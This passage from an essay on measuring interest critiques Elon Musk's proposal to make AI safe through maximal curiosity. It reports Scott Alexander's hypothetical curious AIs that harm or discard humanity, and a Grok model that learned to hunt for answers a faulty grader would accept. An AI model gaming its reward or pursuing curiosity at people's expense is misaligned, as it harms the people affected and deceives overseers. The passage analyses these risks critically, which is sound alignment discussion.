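Quaresma and Graziani surveyed experts in 2026 on what makes a geometry theorem interesting. According to Gangloff, they report six dimensions: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. Height may capture some of the depth, but none of the Mathlib features measures beauty or history. The experts list surprise, yet surprise to a language model was negatively associated with interest, which supports the view that human surprise and a language model's surprise are different.

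An earlier paper from the same project, *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024), proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program that produces theorems, whether it will ever produce an interesting one. A program might first run some other calculation and print an interesting theorem only if that calculation ends, and no algorithm can always tell whether a calculation will end. The proof does not address how well a score can judge a theorem that has already been produced. The paper concludes that programs will have to rely on rules of thumb, and that these should be informed by surveys of experts.

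### Research ideas rated by group leaders

The largest set of expert ratings comes from outside mathematics. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, asked 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, to rate ideas that GPT-4 had written for them, each proposing a collaboration with an unnamed colleague. Gu and Krenn treat interest as a sign that an idea deserves further thought, and they distinguish this from whether the idea is new, important or practical.

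The leaders rated 4,451 ideas from 1 to 5. The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5. In a small comparison with six of the leaders, doctoral students' ideas did about as well as those from GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5.2. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access.

For a third of the ideas, the researchers gave GPT-4 a pair of concepts that a trained network predicted would become highly cited in combination. Those ideas had an average rating of 2.35, below the 2.45 for ideas from random pairs. Ideas involving well-connected and much-cited concepts also tended to get lower ratings. Expected citations are therefore a poor proxy for what these scientists find interesting, even though researchers use citations as one sign of what a community values.

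Gu and Krenn then tested whether a program could predict which ideas would get a 4 or 5. GPT-4o was given the ideas and the rater's recent paper titles but no ratings, and it reached an AUROC of 0.674. GPT-3.5 reached 0.604. A small network, trained on some of the ratings, reached 0.632 using only data about how the concepts are connected in the scientific literature. The leaders had rated about half of the network's top five suggestions highly, twice the rate for random choice. The same leaders' ratings appeared in both its training and its test data, so it may partly have learned which leaders tended to give high ratings.

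Only one person rated each idea, so nobody knows how high these scores could go. The leaders also preferred ideas that involved colleagues close to their own field. Gu and Krenn can't tell whether the leaders disliked interdisciplinary work or cared more about their own subject. If they cared more about their own subject, a program would need information about the person it was choosing for to predict which ideas would be interesting.

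## The proposal to make AI safe by making it maximally curious

Elon Musk has proposed relying on an AI's taste in what is interesting to ensure humanity's survival. Poor taste would matter much more there than in a mathematics program, where it mostly wastes computing time.

### What Musk has said

Musk gave an early version of the idea on Fox News in April 2023, when he announced plans for an AI called TruthGPT. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because they are an interesting part of it (The Decoder, 2023). He compared this to humans, who could exterminate chimpanzees but don't.

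That July he launched his AI company, xAI, and explained its approach to safety in live discussions on Twitter. He thought a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI was probably safest because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably less interesting. According to Dezeen, he preferred this approach to programming an AI with morality and called it the "best thing that I can come up with" for safety.

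Since then he has added other values. In a November 2025 podcast (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025), he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important things for an AI, and put truth first. He still expected curiosity to help, because a curious AI would find it more interesting to see humanity continue than to exterminate it.

Musk gave his fullest account of the proposal in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI with xAI's stated mission, to understand the universe, must be curious and must continue to exist, so it would want intelligence to spread. He said it would also want to find out where humanity is heading. He didn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. He also said that "these things are only probabilities", and that trying was better than not trying.

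In October 2026, at an event for Tesla owners in Texas, Musk again put truth first. He warned against giving an AI contradictory principles and said developers should treat AI well. 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026), a Chinese news report on the event, doesn't mention curiosity. The omission is only weak evidence that he has dropped the idea, since he had defended it at length eight months earlier.

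Musk usually gives the argument in a sentence or two, but it depends on four claims:

1. Developers can make an AI curious in the sense they intend.
2. The AI will find humanity more interesting than anything it could have instead.
3. It will preserve what it finds interesting.
4. It will keep people in a condition that is good for them.

### Getting the right kind of curiosity

Even choosing a definition of curiosity is difficult. An agent rewarded for surprise may prefer a noisy television to people, and one rewarded for compression progress may prefer Yudkowsky's encryption device. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a reply to Musk, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander guessed that most formal definitions of curiosity would give an extremely high score to something people find very boring, such as random noise.

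Alexander's larger objection is that developers couldn't reliably make an AI adopt even a good definition of curiosity. They would reward actions that seem curious, and the AI would learn some goal that fits those rewards, which might not be the one they intended. He imagines an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It passes every test of curiosity, but its learned goal is to know everything about every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it might empty the solar system so that it could be certain of knowing everything there. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children would complicate the world.

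The empty solar system is a danger only if the AI wants to have knowledge rather than to acquire it. Information gain and learning progress reward an agent for acquiring knowledge, and it would soon run out of things to learn in an empty solar system. But both kinds of AI would dig up the same cities and send the same probes during training, so the developers couldn't tell from an AI's behaviour which kind they had. This is the hardest part of Alexander's objection to answer.

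### More interesting than what?

Musk compares a world with humans to one without them, and his usual example of the latter is Mars, which he calls a bunch of rocks. Almost anyone would agree that people are more interesting than rocks. But an AI able to remake the Earth could put many other things there, and it might find some of them more interesting than people.

Patel suggested in the interview that an AI might find people less interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Alexander similarly asks whether an AI that had studied humans for a thousand years might start to find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

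Musk replied to Patel that by eliminating humanity, the AI would gain only a few more robots, identical to the ones it already had, and would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people develop. This is probably the strongest part of his case, because keeping people might use almost none of a spacefaring AI's resources. Schmidhuber, in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), points out that the biosphere gets less than a billionth of the sun's light.

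However, an AI would start out on Earth, with little else in reach. An AI that wanted variety could also build a million different kinds of robot, as Patel suggested, rather than identical ones. Musk's reply doesn't show that people would be more interesting than the last few thousand kinds.

*Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends a check for people who have thought of one way an AI could get what it wants. They should ask how it could get even more if it cared about nothing else. The check can't predict what a superintelligence would do, since the superintelligence might think of something better still. But it can rule out a plan, such as leaving people alone to enjoy themselves, if even a human can think of one that would get the AI more of what it wants.

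An AI might also be interested in the wrong part of us. Alexander imagines that fingerprints turn out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about people, while their food culture follows from a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

### Interest that runs out

An agent can destroy what interests it. In Breakout, Burda's curious agents stayed interested in the wall of bricks only as long as they kept demolishing it.

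A curious AI might not need to keep physical humans, either. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, dispose of the originals as an inconvenience, and learn what it wanted from simulations, most of them crude. Musk's point about losing information doesn't rule this out, because an AI with good enough scans would still have the information.

Interest also tends to fade as understanding grows, and here Schmidhuber's prediction is quite different from Musk's. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he expects AIs to be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. Later, he expects them to be much more interested in one another and to move into space, where most of the resources are. He said the same on the Lex Fridman Podcast, comparing the AIs to people, who lose interest in things they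 understand.

His prediction follows from his formula, since compression progress on people would eventually run out. He therefore needs another reason to expect humanity to survive, and he argues that the AIs won't care enough to kill us. He told The Hindu that humans are much smarter than frogs, and there are still lots of frogs. He made the same argument about ants in an interview with BCG, a consulting firm.

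Yudkowsky and Soares say Schmidhuber believes that AI will by default be fascinated by people and protective of them. In these interviews, Schmidhuber does predict fascination, at least at first, but he predicts indifference rather than protection. Indifference isn't very reassuring, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew about.

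A defender of Musk's proposal could reply that humanity keeps changing. When Herrmann and Schmidhuber predicted that progress runs out, they made an exception for living things, and a civilisation that keeps producing new art, science and politics might be another. If so, an AI's interest could last a very long time. But the AI would then have a reason to prefer whatever kind of civilisation gave it the most to learn, which might not be peaceful or happy.

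### Interest without care

Musk's proposal, in its original form, relies on curiosity alone. A doctor who was only curious would want to let a disease nobody had seen before run its course and record each stage, while a doctor who cared about the patient would want to cure it at once, even though that would end the most interesting case of their career. Most doctors feel both, and medicine has rules for when the two conflict.

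Alexander argues, in short, that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this "rarely ends well for the ...". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He adds that researchers have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they returned to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

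Musk's own attitude to the future shows that someone can find an outcome interesting, even a catastrophe, without approving of it. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, but that he would want to be there to see it even if it turned out badly (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

Musk's comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show what curiosity would do by itself. He told Patel that people could have killed all the chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them. But people also have sympathy, which may explain their restraint. Patel asked whether a protected area was the best humans could hope for. Musk answered that he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it to. That would make concern for humanity a separate goal, though he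 had hoped it would follow from curiosity.

### Curiosity as a drive and as a means

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how an AI might learn in the way a brain does, thinks developers may well need to build in curiosity. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* lists it among the innate drives that are plausibly essential for general intelligence. Byrnes thinks a general intelligence could do without the human drive to be kind to one's friends. A developer could therefore make a very capable AI that is curious but has no drive to be kind.

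Byrnes considers the curiosity drive bad for alignment, because the AI might satisfy it at the expense of things people value. He gives the example of an AI that finds him in a burning house. It cares about his welfare but is also very curious about how people behave when they are on fire, so it feels torn about rescuing him. More concern for his welfare would help, and more curiosity would make the situation worse.

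Byrnes also doesn't think the drive has to be permanent. People often look for information they aren't curious about, as when someone reads a boring book because it will help with a project. An AI that wanted to save someone from a fire could likewise consider every exit simply because that makes a rescue more likely. Byrnes suggests developers could perhaps turn the curiosity drive off once an AI is intelligent enough to know when it needs to learn more.

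One objection is that circumstances change, and an AI without curiosity might fail to notice a fire hose or a hot floor. Byrnes compares this objection to insisting that a chess program needs an innate desire to protect its queen. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, had no such desire and protected its queen when that helped it win. The analogy is less convincing early in training, when rewards may be rare, but Byrnes agrees that a curiosity drive is probably essential then.

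If he is right, developers can get the useful part of curiosity without making curiosity a final goal. An AI does have to investigate the universe to understand it, as Musk says, but an AI whose goal was to cure diseases would also have to investigate a great deal.

### Curiosity alongside other values

Alexander calls understanding the universe a very admirable goal for an AI, but objects to making curiosity the whole alignment strategy. Musk's list of truth, beauty and curiosity is a better proposal than maximal curiosity alone, and may be a step towards a broader set of values.

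Adding truth as a goal doesn't make an AI care about people, though. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so someone can be rigorous about physics while serving terrible ends. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that healthy, free and happy humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

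Adding concern for people would help, but its weight relative to curiosity matters. Suppose an AI values a unit of human welfare nine times as much as a unit of knowledge. It will still run an experiment that lowers human welfare by one unit for an expected gain of ten units of knowledge, and a clever AI will be good at finding such experiments. A firm rule against harming people, like the rules that limit medical research, would be safer than a high weight, provided developers could get the AI to follow it.

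Another possibility is to make the AI especially curious about what people want. An AI that means to help people needs to find this out, and many of the horrors Alexander describes come from an AI that never asks. But a con artist also studies what people want, so this curiosity would help people only if the AI also wanted to respect their wishes.

Musk wanted to avoid explicit values because programming morality into an AI raises the question of whose morality to use. Alexander sympathises, and doesn't want to permanently give an AI the exact values of one group in San Francisco. But "interesting" raises the same question, because someone has to decide what counts as interesting. If nobody does, the AI's standard for it will be an accidental result of training.

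Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to obey. Musk would presumably answer that orders won't work on something far more intelligent than the people giving them. If so, the AI's values matter more than anything else about it, which is a reason to give it concern for people directly.

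### Evidence from present models

Nobody appears to have tested the proposal by giving an advanced AI curiosity as its main goal and observing how it treats people. Grok is not such a test, because the training that Musk describes rewards it for answers that a grading program accepts. He told Patel that future training would mostly check whether a design works in the real world.

Some evidence exists about whether developers can give a model the values they intend. In July 2025, after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. Yudkowsky and Soares take the episode as a sign that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. It shows that a reasonable-sounding instruction can go badly wrong. But adding an instruction before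 a conversation is a much weaker way to shape a model's behavior than training, so the episode reveals little about what a model trained to be curious would do.

In October 2026, Musk described looking through the training records of a new version of Grok and finding that the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong. He said the model then searched for whatever answer would pass instead of the correct one. Musk mentioned this mainly to argue that developers should treat AI better, but it also shows a reward meant for truth rewarding something else. xAI could find the mistake because those questions had correct answers to compare with the grader's. A grader for curiosity would have to judge which questions were worth asking, and its mistakes would be much harder to spot.
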